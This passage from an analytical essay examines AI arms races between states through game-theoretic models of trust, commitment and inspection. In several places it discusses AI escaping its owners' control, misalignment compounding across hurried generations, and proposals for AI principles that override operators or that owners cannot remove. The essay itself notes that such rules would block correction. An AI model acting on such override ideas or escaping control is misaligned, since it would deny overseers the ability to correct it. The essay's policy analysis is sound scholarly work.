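These calculations treat the two outcomes as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman do the same because, they argue, a state that cares most about its own survival loses everything in both. But they also quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A government that shared his view would give more weight to misalignment, and would value proof of alignment more than the table suggests.

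### Why good intentions today are not enough

A peaceful government might try to reduce the other part of the fear by showing that it means no harm. But intentions can change, as Jervis points out, and powerful AI could greatly increase what a government would gain by changing its mind. States have a commitment problem when they cannot bind themselves now not to use greater power they gain later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem by asking how a United States that may be about to gain a decisive advantage could convince its adversaries that it would never use that advantage to destroy them as independent states.

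Patell and Guest call one difficulty "type shift": the people in charge may leave office, or may want different things once they have the power to get them. No leader has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would give, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how a leader would behave with that much. They call the other difficulty "power shift", meaning that a penalty that would restrain a state now may matter little to it later. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt any country today, but might hardly matter to one whose economy AI had multiplied many times. Patell and Guest cite a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a coming change in the balance of power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information. If that is right, even perfect inspection would not solve the problem.

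Patell and Guest review the usual ways states make promises believable, most of which work badly here. A public promise helps if breaking it would damage a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage would need their cooperation much less.

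An expensive gesture made in advance would not help much either. Suppose a state with modest aims would pay up to $10 billion to avoid a preventive attack, meaning an attack intended to stop it from growing stronger later. A state that secretly plans to dominate the world has more to gain from avoiding such an attack, so it might pay $100 billion. The rival learns nothing from the payment, because the aggressive state would pay any amount that the modest one would.

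A better stake would be something that the state loses only if it attacks. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal policy. A stake large enough to deter an aggressive government might be more than any government would agree to risk, and a state with powerful AI might be able to retake the chips by force.

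Domestic law offers some restraint. Congress could pass a law giving itself a say before any first strike, but the wording would matter. Patell and Guest mention a 2014 bill, which never became law, that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack run by AI might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A later Congress could also repeal such a law.

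Even if a rival judges the present government correctly, other people may end up controlling the AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. They suggest that a superintelligence would therefore need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

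The commitment problem is less severe if the rival is unsure that the danger exists. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether this particular state will get one, and whether the state would abuse that advantage. If the rival gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, it would put the chance of abuse at their product, 0.05. The state's promise not to abuse its advantage also needs to hold only until the rival catches up. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could itself help states make binding commitments, though nobody has yet shown how.

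### Telling a defensive AI from an offensive one

A peaceful state cannot easily reassure its rivals by building only defensive AI. Jervis asked whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and this is hard with general-purpose AI because the same system may both plan an invasion and schedule hospital appointments.

A state could try to build a powerful AI that lacks dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest expect this to take deliberate effort, because such abilities may appear by themselves as an AI becomes more generally capable. Even without them, the AI might still be dangerous. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in chemistry or materials that engineers then used to build them. To avoid this, the AI would have to stay out of much of ordinary science, and few governments would want to pay for an AI like that.

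Leaving AI to private companies does not make it look more peaceful either. When Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite. They had some reason to, since governments can buy what companies make. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million.

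The prospects are somewhat better for weapons that an AI controls or helps design. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that could sense their surroundings and would fire only in response to an attack. The electronic locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although, as Patell and Guest observe, they restrain individuals and not the military as a whole. A rival would also need to check that the owner could not secretly change the conditions under which a shield fires, which depends mostly on software.

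### Three objections

A sceptic may say that capability explains all of this and alignment adds nothing. States have always feared strong neighbours, and a rival that fears both aligned and misaligned AI apparently fears power itself. The sceptic is right that without capability there would be nothing to fear, whether or not the AI was aligned. Alignment also makes little difference to the total between bitter enemies, as the first column of the table shows.

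Capability alone cannot explain which states are afraid or what would calm them. Britain does not arm itself against American nuclear missiles because it does not expect the United States to fire them at it, but it would still have reason to fear an American AI that escaped American control. If Britain put the chance of hostile use at 0.01 and the chance of misalignment at 0.1, it would put the total danger at about 0.11, nearly all of it from misalignment. Alignment also affects how a frightened state can respond, since threats and bargains may work on a government that controls its AI but would do little against an AI that has escaped.

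Another objection is that a rival can rely on the owner's self-interest, since the owner would be among the first victims of a misaligned AI. This is a strong objection, because the shared danger gives the two states a common interest that they lack over most weapons, and it should lower a rival's estimate of *m*. But an owner that wants an aligned AI may not know how to build one, and a prudent owner may still accept a risk that its neighbours would not. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, with results that it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would accept the 10 per cent, and would expose other countries to the same risk without giving them a say.

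Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials could tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more if they saw falling behind as the alternative. They report that, before the first atomic test, Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The owner's self-interest also has no bearing on *h*. Patell and Guest note that a government would want its models to follow instructions anyway, so spending money on alignment does little to show that it will use them with restraint.

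One hopeful objection is that an AI aligned with everyone's interests would threaten no one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this as a matter of logic. The misuse argument depends on an AI serving one group and ignoring the interests of people outside it. If the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside. The conflict between alignment and safety from one's rivals therefore comes from the choice to align AI with a particular government or company, not from the idea of alignment itself.

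Governments are likely to choose a partisan AI over an impartial one, and a government that chooses an impartial AI can later change its mind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that a tiny amount of further training can undo the behaviour that developers have instilled in current models. Whoever holds an impartial AI can therefore make it partisan, so a rival would have to trust the holder much as before. They also recognise intermediate cases, in which a partly aligned AI is safe enough not to take over and still of limited use to a conqueror. They favour research aimed at such cases, but warn that a partly aligned AI could also be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and unreliable enough to escape later.

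A more modest version is to train AI to respect the sovereignty of other states. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write this into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Adopting the rule would signal some goodwill even if it were easy to remove. To be a guarantee, it would have to survive from each generation of AI to the next, because an AI that respects sovereignty could otherwise help to build a successor that does not. But a rule that the owner cannot remove is also dangerous, because engineers need to be able to correct mistakes in an AI's goals. Making the rule permanent would lower the chance of hostile use and probably raise the chance of an uncorrectable accident, so a rival might gain little overall.

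### How bad a case should a government assume?

A government faces an opaque lead when it cannot check the size, alignment or purpose of a rival's advantage. It will be tempted to make a worst-case assumption, planning as if the most dangerous possibility it cannot rule out were true. Acting on that assumption without waiting for better evidence is sensible when the danger is physically plausible, the harm would be irreversible, and the precaution is easy and unthreatening, such as repairing the government's own computer networks. A precaution that frightens the rival is harder to justify, because it may provoke the hostility it was meant to guard against.

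A worst-case assumption also has to be possible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple test of whether a lead is large enough to be decisive. Their model concerns rival AIs, not states. The leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. Suppose the leader needs 6 days, and the follower is 60 days behind and needs 3 days for its defence. The leader wins easily. If the leader needs 30 days and the follower is only 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and the attack comes too late. When they allow for a few days' uncertainty in each figure, the leader's chance of winning is close to 1 in the first case and about 0.003 in the second.

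The same technical lead may be decisive or almost harmless, depending on how fast attack and defence are. A nuclear-armed state also already has a powerful deterrent. To gain a decisive advantage over it, an attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest note that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. A planner who treats each improvement in a rival's AI as the start of world domination is assuming that all of these conditions will hold.

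Assuming that a rival's AI is both wholly out of control and a perfect instrument of its government also exaggerates the threat. A nervous planner who puts the probability of each danger at 0.6 and adds them together gets 1.2, which is not a probability. The formula gives 0.84, which is still alarming, but such high figures would need evidence. On misalignment, Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. Although the rival would have to live with the consequences either way, a government is justified in giving the rival's AI some real chance of being misaligned, but not in planning as if misalignment were certain.

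## How doubt about a rival turns into a race

A government that doubts its rival can hold back its own AI programme and hope that the rival does the same, or it can race. Both governments may prefer that nobody races, but each knows that holding back alone could leave it at the other's mercy. Whether they race depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back, and on how confident each needs to be before it will hold back itself.

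### How much confidence is enough

Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too. They also call it the stag hunt, after an example by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who waits for it while his partner chases hares goes hungry.

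Suppose that two states choose once, at the same time, and that each values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability the state assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing if *q* is at least 1/2.

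Now suppose falling behind would be a disaster, so a state that restrains itself alone gets −10 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if *q* is at least 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A government that is 80 per cent sure its rival will show restraint should restrain itself in the first case and race in the second, although it wants peace and trusts its rival just as much in both.

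Let *L* be what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, compared with racing too. Let *G* be what it gains by holding back when its rival also holds back, compared with racing alone. To justify holding back, the state must be at least *L* / (*L* + *G*) confident that its rival will do the same. In the example, *L* rose from 1 to 11 while *G* stayed at 1. A planner who treats every AI lead as decisive is assuming a large *L*, and will demand near-certainty that the rival will hold back even if the true loss would be modest.

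The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust between states on games of this kind, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book. In his sense, a state trusts a rival when it thinks the rival is likely enough to prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) restates his model with two types of state. Normal states have the preferences of the assurance game, and bad states always race. Two normal states can keep the peace only if each puts the chance that the other is bad below a cutoff, which is 1/2 for the first set of payoffs above and 1/12 for the second.

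Both states have to pass this test. Suppose everyone knows that state A is normal, but A thinks state B is probably bad. A will race, and B, even if it is normal too, will foresee this and race as well. A state can therefore prove its own good faith completely and still end up racing because it does not trust the other. Even when both states are below the cutoff, peace is possible but not certain, since a state that expects its rival to race for any reason will race too.

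### Misreadings and first steps

Kydd expected tragic spirals between two normal states to make up a small share of conflicts, particularly as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this for states that deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes misread each other. Two normal states eventually learn that they can trust each other if both know when a misreading has happened. But often only one sees the misleading evidence. It responds to what it takes for racing, and the other, which had been holding back, sees an unprovoked hostile act. The two can then remain stuck in conflict, and the chance of that can stay substantial even when misreadings are very rare. AI seems likely to produce private misreadings, because a government seldom knows what foreign analysts have concluded from a photograph of its new data centre.

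When the stakes are high, an occasional misreading can start a race even in a single exchange. Suppose A chooses first while B watches, and B starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that A is bad and mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten. If B thinks it sees A racing, its suspicion should rise to about 34 per cent, far above the cutoff of 1/12, so B races. A has to allow for this before it chooses. With the −10 payoff, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B is bad is below about 6 per cent. If B never misread A, that limit would be about 15 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when both choose at once. Choosing first in view of a rival therefore helps a peaceful state if the rival reads its choice accurately, but leaves it worse off if the rival often misreads it.

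States can build trust by starting small. Suppose two states first try restraint with a tenth of the usual stakes, and decide about full restraint only after seeing what the other did. If bad states always race, a normal state needs to be only about 34 per cent confident that its rival is also normal to take the first step, compared with 92 per cent for full restraint straight away. It would lose little if the rival cheated, and would learn what kind of state the rival is.

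A clever aggressor would behave well in the trial and cheat when more was at stake. Kydd found that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The first step must therefore be risky enough to deter an aggressor but not a peaceful state. If both governments think they could lose their independence by falling behind in AI even briefly, there may be no such step.

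### How a small doubt spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that when states differ by degrees, even a very small chance of meeting a bad state can give other states a reason to race. If every state is simply normal or bad, a chance that small gives a normal state no reason to race.

In the model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds loses an amount that only it knows, which may include money, moral reluctance and the other things its leaders would have liked to do. It also gains a little if its rival has not built. A state that does not build while its rival does loses *d*.

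Suppose the possible costs of racing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gain from racing alone is 0.05, and *d* is 1. States with costs below 0.05 will race whatever their rivals do, and there is a 5 per cent chance that any given rival is one of them. A state with a cost of 0.09 would not race against a rival that was sure to hold back. But with a 5 per cent chance that its rival will race, racing is worth 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975 to it, which exceeds its cost, so it races. The same is true of every state with a cost below 0.0975, so a state that knows this must reckon with a 9.75 per cent chance of facing a racer. That draws in states with slightly higher costs, and so on.

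If all states with costs below *x* race, the new cutoff is 0.05 + (*d* − 0.05)*x*. The table shows the share of possible states that race after repeated steps of this reasoning.

| Step | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 9.1% |

When *d* is 1, the cutoff gradually rises to 1 and every state races, although 95 per cent of possible states would have been content with mutual restraint. When *d* is 0.5, the cutoff stops rising near 0.09.

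Baliga and Sjöström's theorem does not cover the second column. They assume that falling behind is worse than the highest cost any state might face, so every state would race if it were sure its rival was racing. With costs between 0 and 1, this means *d* must be above 1. In the first column *d* is exactly 1, and in the second, half of all possible states would rather fall behind than race. Under the paper's assumption, if costs are evenly spread, every state always races, however small the gain from racing alone.

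Under the paper's assumptions, the process can stop if costs are distributed differently. Suppose low costs are rare, so that the chance of a cost below *x* is *x*², and let *d* be 1.2. The process can then stop when only about 0.3 per cent of possible states race, though everyone would still race if they expected everyone else to. So the result depends on how many governments are almost willing to race anyway. There may be quite a few for AI, because companies expect to profit from the same systems that frighten foreign governments, which lowers the cost of racing compared with a weapon like a battleship that earns nothing in peacetime.

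The model also requires each side to reason at length about what the other thinks. With *d* at 1, it takes 45 steps of this reasoning to bring 90 per cent of possible states into the race, and few cabinets reason that way, though nervous officials may decide to race without going through the steps. The model also assumes that the two states' costs are unrelated and that each state knows everything about the game except the other's cost.

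That last assumption matters because no contagion can occur if one side's cost is public knowledge. In the first column, a state with a publicly known cost above 0.0975 could hold back, and so could any rival with a cost above 0.05, because neither would need to worry about what the other suspected. One state's openness could thus help both a great deal if the remaining doubt is small. A's openness does not help if A seriously suspects B, as in the earlier example.

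Talk can also help, even if nobody can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström construct a case in which each state first declares itself a dove or a hawk. Peaceful states say "dove", and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to catch their rivals unarmed. States in between say "hawk", because they most want to know what the other side will do. Two self-declared hawks both hold back, and a hawk and a dove both build. Two self-declared doves hold back unless one was lying. If the most aggressive states are rare enough, most meetings are between honest doves and the chance of a race falls close to zero. Governments would have to understand these messages in the same way, and there is always another outcome in which they ignore each other's words.

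One state's racing doesn't always provoke its rival to race. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), one side's hostility makes the other more hostile when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other more likely to back down. A spiral therefore becomes plausible when states believe that AI will reward whoever moves first.

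### Two readings of the AI race

The discussion so far has been about states that prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If each would rather race alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Trust cannot solve this problem, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

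In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each game applies. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

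Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The report gives the condition without numbers. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. The table shows a country's payoffs in this example with a low and a high shared cost.

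| | Rival on baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline, *c* = 15** | 60 | 25 |
| **Accelerate, *c* = 15** | 65 | 45 |
| **Baseline, *c* = 40** | 60 | 0 |
| **Accelerate, *c* = 40** | 40 | 20 |

In the upper half, accelerating is always better. In the lower half, it is better only if the rival accelerates, so restraint makes sense if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least 20/40, or 1/2. If the rival accelerates, a country that holds back still faces the shared danger and only lowers its own chance of winning.

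Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, because states would race only if they expected others to. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too.

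The two readings rest on different assumptions about how dangerous it is to race alone. Katzke and Futerman think a lone racer would risk war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system, and that these risks outweigh the prize. Abraham and colleagues leave this open. Their title names one possible case, and they accept that the other would follow if both governments came to believe the dangers exceeded the first mover's advantage.

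Leaders' beliefs about that advantage matter as much as the truth. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that policymakers will have relatively little reason to race or keep secrets if they doubt that AGI will be revolutionary. In RAND's terms, they would see a small difference between *A* and *B*.

Katzke and Futerman may underestimate how confident states need to be in a rival's restraint. They are right that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive. But they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which could make restraint alone far worse than the 0 they assign it. If restraint alone were worth −80 and their other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be 91 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. They could answer that mutual racing would be nearly as disastrous. If mutual racing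 were worth −79, the threshold would return to 1 in 9.

A state's reason to join a race depends largely on whether racing would protect it from its rival. A state that fears conquest may think its own AI would deter an attack. If it instead fears that the rival's AI will escape control, it has less reason to race, because a second hurried project would do little to prevent that and might produce another runaway AI.

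### When each side trusts only its own AI

That last argument assumes that a state worries about its own AI too. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that both countries have the same view of the risks. But when two states cannot verify each other's AI alignment, each may be confident that its own accelerated AI would be safe and fear only the rival's.

This changes the lower half of the table. Suppose each country expects to lose 40 only if the rival accelerates and wins. Against a rival on the baseline path, accelerating now seems worth 80 instead of 40, compared with 60 for restraint. Against an accelerating rival, accelerating seems worth 40 and restraint only 10. Both countries therefore accelerate, each believing its own systems are the safe ones. If each country's systems are as dangerous as its rival believes, each ends up with 20 instead of the 60 it would have had if both had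 shown restraint.

Two states with an interest in mutual restraint can thus create a prisoner's dilemma by trusting their own engineers to make AI safe. Proof that the rival's AI was aligned would make the race less urgent, but each country would still gain by accelerating. Evidence that its own AI might be unsafe would be more effective, because it would give a country a reason not to accelerate even if it was sure that the rival would hold back. Joint research into how alignment fails could therefore do more than safety certificates to reduce the pressure to race.

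### What inspectors would have to do

In a trust dilemma, inspection only has to raise each side's confidence that the other is holding back above its threshold. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is holding back, and that inspectors would clear an innocent rival 95 per cent of the time. If they would also wrongly clear 30 per cent of cheats, a clean report should raise the government's confidence to about 68 per cent. That is enough if the threshold is 1/2, but if it is 11/12, the inspectors must wrongly clear no more than about 6 per cent of cheats. Katzke and Futerman add that inspection may matter most at the start, because trust could then grow as each state watched the other keep the agreement.

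In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by accelerating even when inspectors confirm that its rival is holding back, so cheating must carry a penalty. Abraham and colleagues consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other doing so. If the shared cost is at the low value of 15, and the countries' payoffs before AGI arrives are the same whatever they choose, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is more than 15/20, or 75 per cent. Even fairly slow inspectors could therefore deter cheating.

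But the calculation makes inspection look more effective than it is, because it assumes that a country caught cheating has no head start. It also ignores any profits that an accelerating country makes before AGI arrives, which would make cheating more tempting. And the threat weakens as AGI gets closer, since a country that cheats then has a better chance of finishing first.

Inspectors would also look for different things under the two readings. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means having no superintelligence project, so inspectors could focus on chips and large sites. In RAND's model, both countries are already building AGI, and restraint means building it carefully. Inspectors would then have to judge how much effort a rival was putting into safety and whether that effort was working, so they would face the hardest questions about alignment.

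### How racing can undo alignment

A state may begin a race with an aligned AI and end it with a misaligned one, because racing means repeatedly replacing the AI with a more powerful successor. Even a small loss of care can compound over these generations. Suppose a careful developer has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its AI aligned from one generation to the next. After ten generations, the chance that its AI is still aligned is about 90 per cent. If haste lowers the chance for each generation to 95 per cent, the chance after ten is about 60 per cent, and the chance that two hurried rivals both still have aligned AI is about 36 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent and never repaired.

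In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that haste makes AI less likely to be safe, mainly by taking time and people away from testing. Developers cut corners because powerful AI is hard to build safely and being first brings rewards. He thinks competition between companies already has this effect, and that the consequences will grow as governments adopt AI for national security. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with slower growth. But its owner is also most likely to lose control of it when it grows that fast.

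Self-interest should lead a government to fix the faults it notices in its AI. That motive is weaker for faults that appear only in unusual situations, which hurried tests are also likely to miss. A state with a comfortable lead could slow down to look for them, but if both sides hide their progress, the leader may not know it is ahead.

Rivals will see the haste even if they cannot see its results. The rival in the previous section that distrusted the government put the danger at 0.28. If it learns that the other state has cut its testing time, and therefore doubles its estimate of the chance of misalignment from 0.1 to 0.2, its estimate of the danger rises to 0.36. This gives it more reason to hurry, and if it does, the other state has more reason to hurry too. Even if both governments were right about their own AI when the race began, they may be wrong about it a few generations later.

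### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that reaching AGI quickly could make the world more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have or how they would react. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty causes governments to miscalculate, a shorter period of it should lead to fewer miscalculations.

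She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for example to estimate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or when a proxy war might escalate. States and companies would build their own simulation platforms and agree on common assumptions and formats, since she considers a single system run by the United Nations unrealistic. Rivals that disagreed about each other's intentions might at least reach similar forecasts of what a given move would do.

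Kreps recognises that secretly developed "almost-AGIs" could fail unpredictably and that leaders might treat a flawed forecast as neutral truth. Errors could also build up over a chain of decisions and cause an escalation nobody intended. She thinks earlier testing and shared procedures for handling failures could reduce these risks.

Brundage holds that speed is itself the danger, because it leads to corner-cutting and produces changes faster than governments can absorb. Simple arithmetic helps compare the two positions. Halving a period of uncertainty makes the world safer only if it less than doubles the risk in each remaining year. If the period lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster each year, the total risk is about 33 per cent. Halving the period would cut this to about 18 per cent if the annual risk stayed the same, but if the rush raised the annual risk to 5 per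 cent, the total over ten years would be about 40 per cent.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the wait for AGI will be. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, a long wait that acceleration could shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, acceleration would remove only a little uncertainty and would leave governments less time to develop verification methods. AGI's arrival might not end the uncertainty either. Rivals would still want to know who controlled the new system and what its owners would do with it, and a forecast from a rival's AI would be hard to trust if nobody could verify its alignment.

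Kreps's argument also assumes that key governments and companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the details stay secret. This openness would ease the security dilemma at any pace of development, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit she describes would come from going faster. Openness may also be difficult to maintain during a race. Kreps acknowledges that a state could lose out if it opens up and its rival does not, and that a government betting on a temporary lead may prefer to hide that lead.

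## Why each side hides its AI, and what hiding does

A state with aligned AI and peaceful plans would gain a lot if its rival believed in both, because the rival would then have less reason to race. The obvious way to convince the rival is to let it inspect the state's AI, but the state may refuse, often for the same reasons as a state with something to hide.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A state that is ahead in AI has to worry about theft and attack. A model's weights are a computer file, so a rival that copies them has the model itself, and a rival that learns only the training method may be able to build its own. A rival that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage may also want to attack before that happens.

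A state that is behind hides its weakness, because a rival that knew of it might demand more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found this fear in British records from the early 1930s. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also wanted to hide the weakness from France, which they feared would stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

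Other laggards bluff. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) says he hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give up. Instead, the United States sped up. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The boast cannot fully explain the American buildup, though, because the United States built most of its missiles after 1961.

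Either side may also hide safety failures. The Soviet Union had already signed a treaty banning biological weapons when anthrax from one of its biological weapons laboratories caused an outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. A government that admitted losing control of an AI system would confirm its rival's fears, and a detailed account might show the rival how to make the system misbehave again.

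A rival can put little trust in a state's own account of its AI, because the state has so many reasons to mislead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why governments fight when they could agree beforehand on roughly what a war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting. One answer is the commitment problem. The other is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reasons to misrepresent both.

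Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and state A would win half the time. A expects 40 from a war, so it will reject any settlement that gives it less. If B wrongly thinks A would win only one time in five, B expects 70 from fighting and will offer A at most 30. They fight, although any settlement giving A between 40 and 60 would have left both better off than war.

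A could try to correct B's mistake, but a weaker A would make the same claims, so B has no reason to believe them. A could prove its claims, but doing so may destroy its advantage. Fearon's example is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. To persuade the Russians, the Japanese would have had to explain how they planned to win, which would have helped the Russians stop them. A state whose AI had found a way into its rival's missile-warning computers would face the same problem, because demonstrating it would let the rival block it.

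### Choosing to be unpredictable

Fearon assumes that each side knows things the other does not. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains how states create that ignorance. In its models, neither state has secrets at the start. Each decides how much to arm, then they bargain, and they fight if bargaining fails. In a large class of these models, states have reasons to keep each other uncertain about exactly how strong they are, even though this creates a risk of war.

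If a rival was sure that a state had bought 100 missiles, and always settled on terms that reflected them, the state could secretly buy only 50 and get the same terms for less money, since no war would expose the shortfall. The rival would foresee this and offer less. But if the rival assumed the state had only 50, the state might do better by secretly buying 100 and fighting. The rival can't safely rely on any fixed number, so the state's purchases become hard to predict. A government could create the same uncertainty about AI by never disclosing how many chips it has or what its best model can do.

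Coe and Vaynman object that theories of this kind assume that rivals cannot fully observe a state's arming, even though the state can make it observable by letting inspectors in. They think states refuse inspectors mainly to protect other secrets. If they are right, a state should accept an AI inspection that reveals its compliance and nothing else. But a state that values its rivals' uncertainty may refuse even that inspection unless it gets something in return.

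### The transparency-security tradeoff

Inspection intrusive enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets or weaknesses the rival can exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. Inspectors need enough access to deter the monitored state from cheating. But if they get too much, the monitoring state may prefer to use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively.

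A simplified version shows how the two requirements can conflict. A state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught, so inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. Access runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of catching a cheat equals the level of access. The inspecting state gets 50 from keeping the agreement, while an attack is worth 30 plus 25 times the access it has had. It will keep the agreement if access is no more than 0.8, so any level from 0.6 to 0.8 meets both requirements. If access were more useful to an attacker, so that an attack was worth 30 plus 40 times the access, the upper limit would drop to 0.5. That is below the 0.6 needed to deter cheating, so no level of access would meet both requirements.

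Coe and Vaynman find that without the tradeoff, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The first state could allow full inspections without weakening its security, and the second would see any cheating at once. In their model, then, fear of cheating prevents arms control only when the inspections that would ease that fear would also endanger the inspected state.

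Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how a complying state can look guilty. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic enemies to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide.

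Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, because proof that Saddam had disarmed might not have satisfied a government already trying to remove him. But the case shows that a refusal of inspection is easy to misread.

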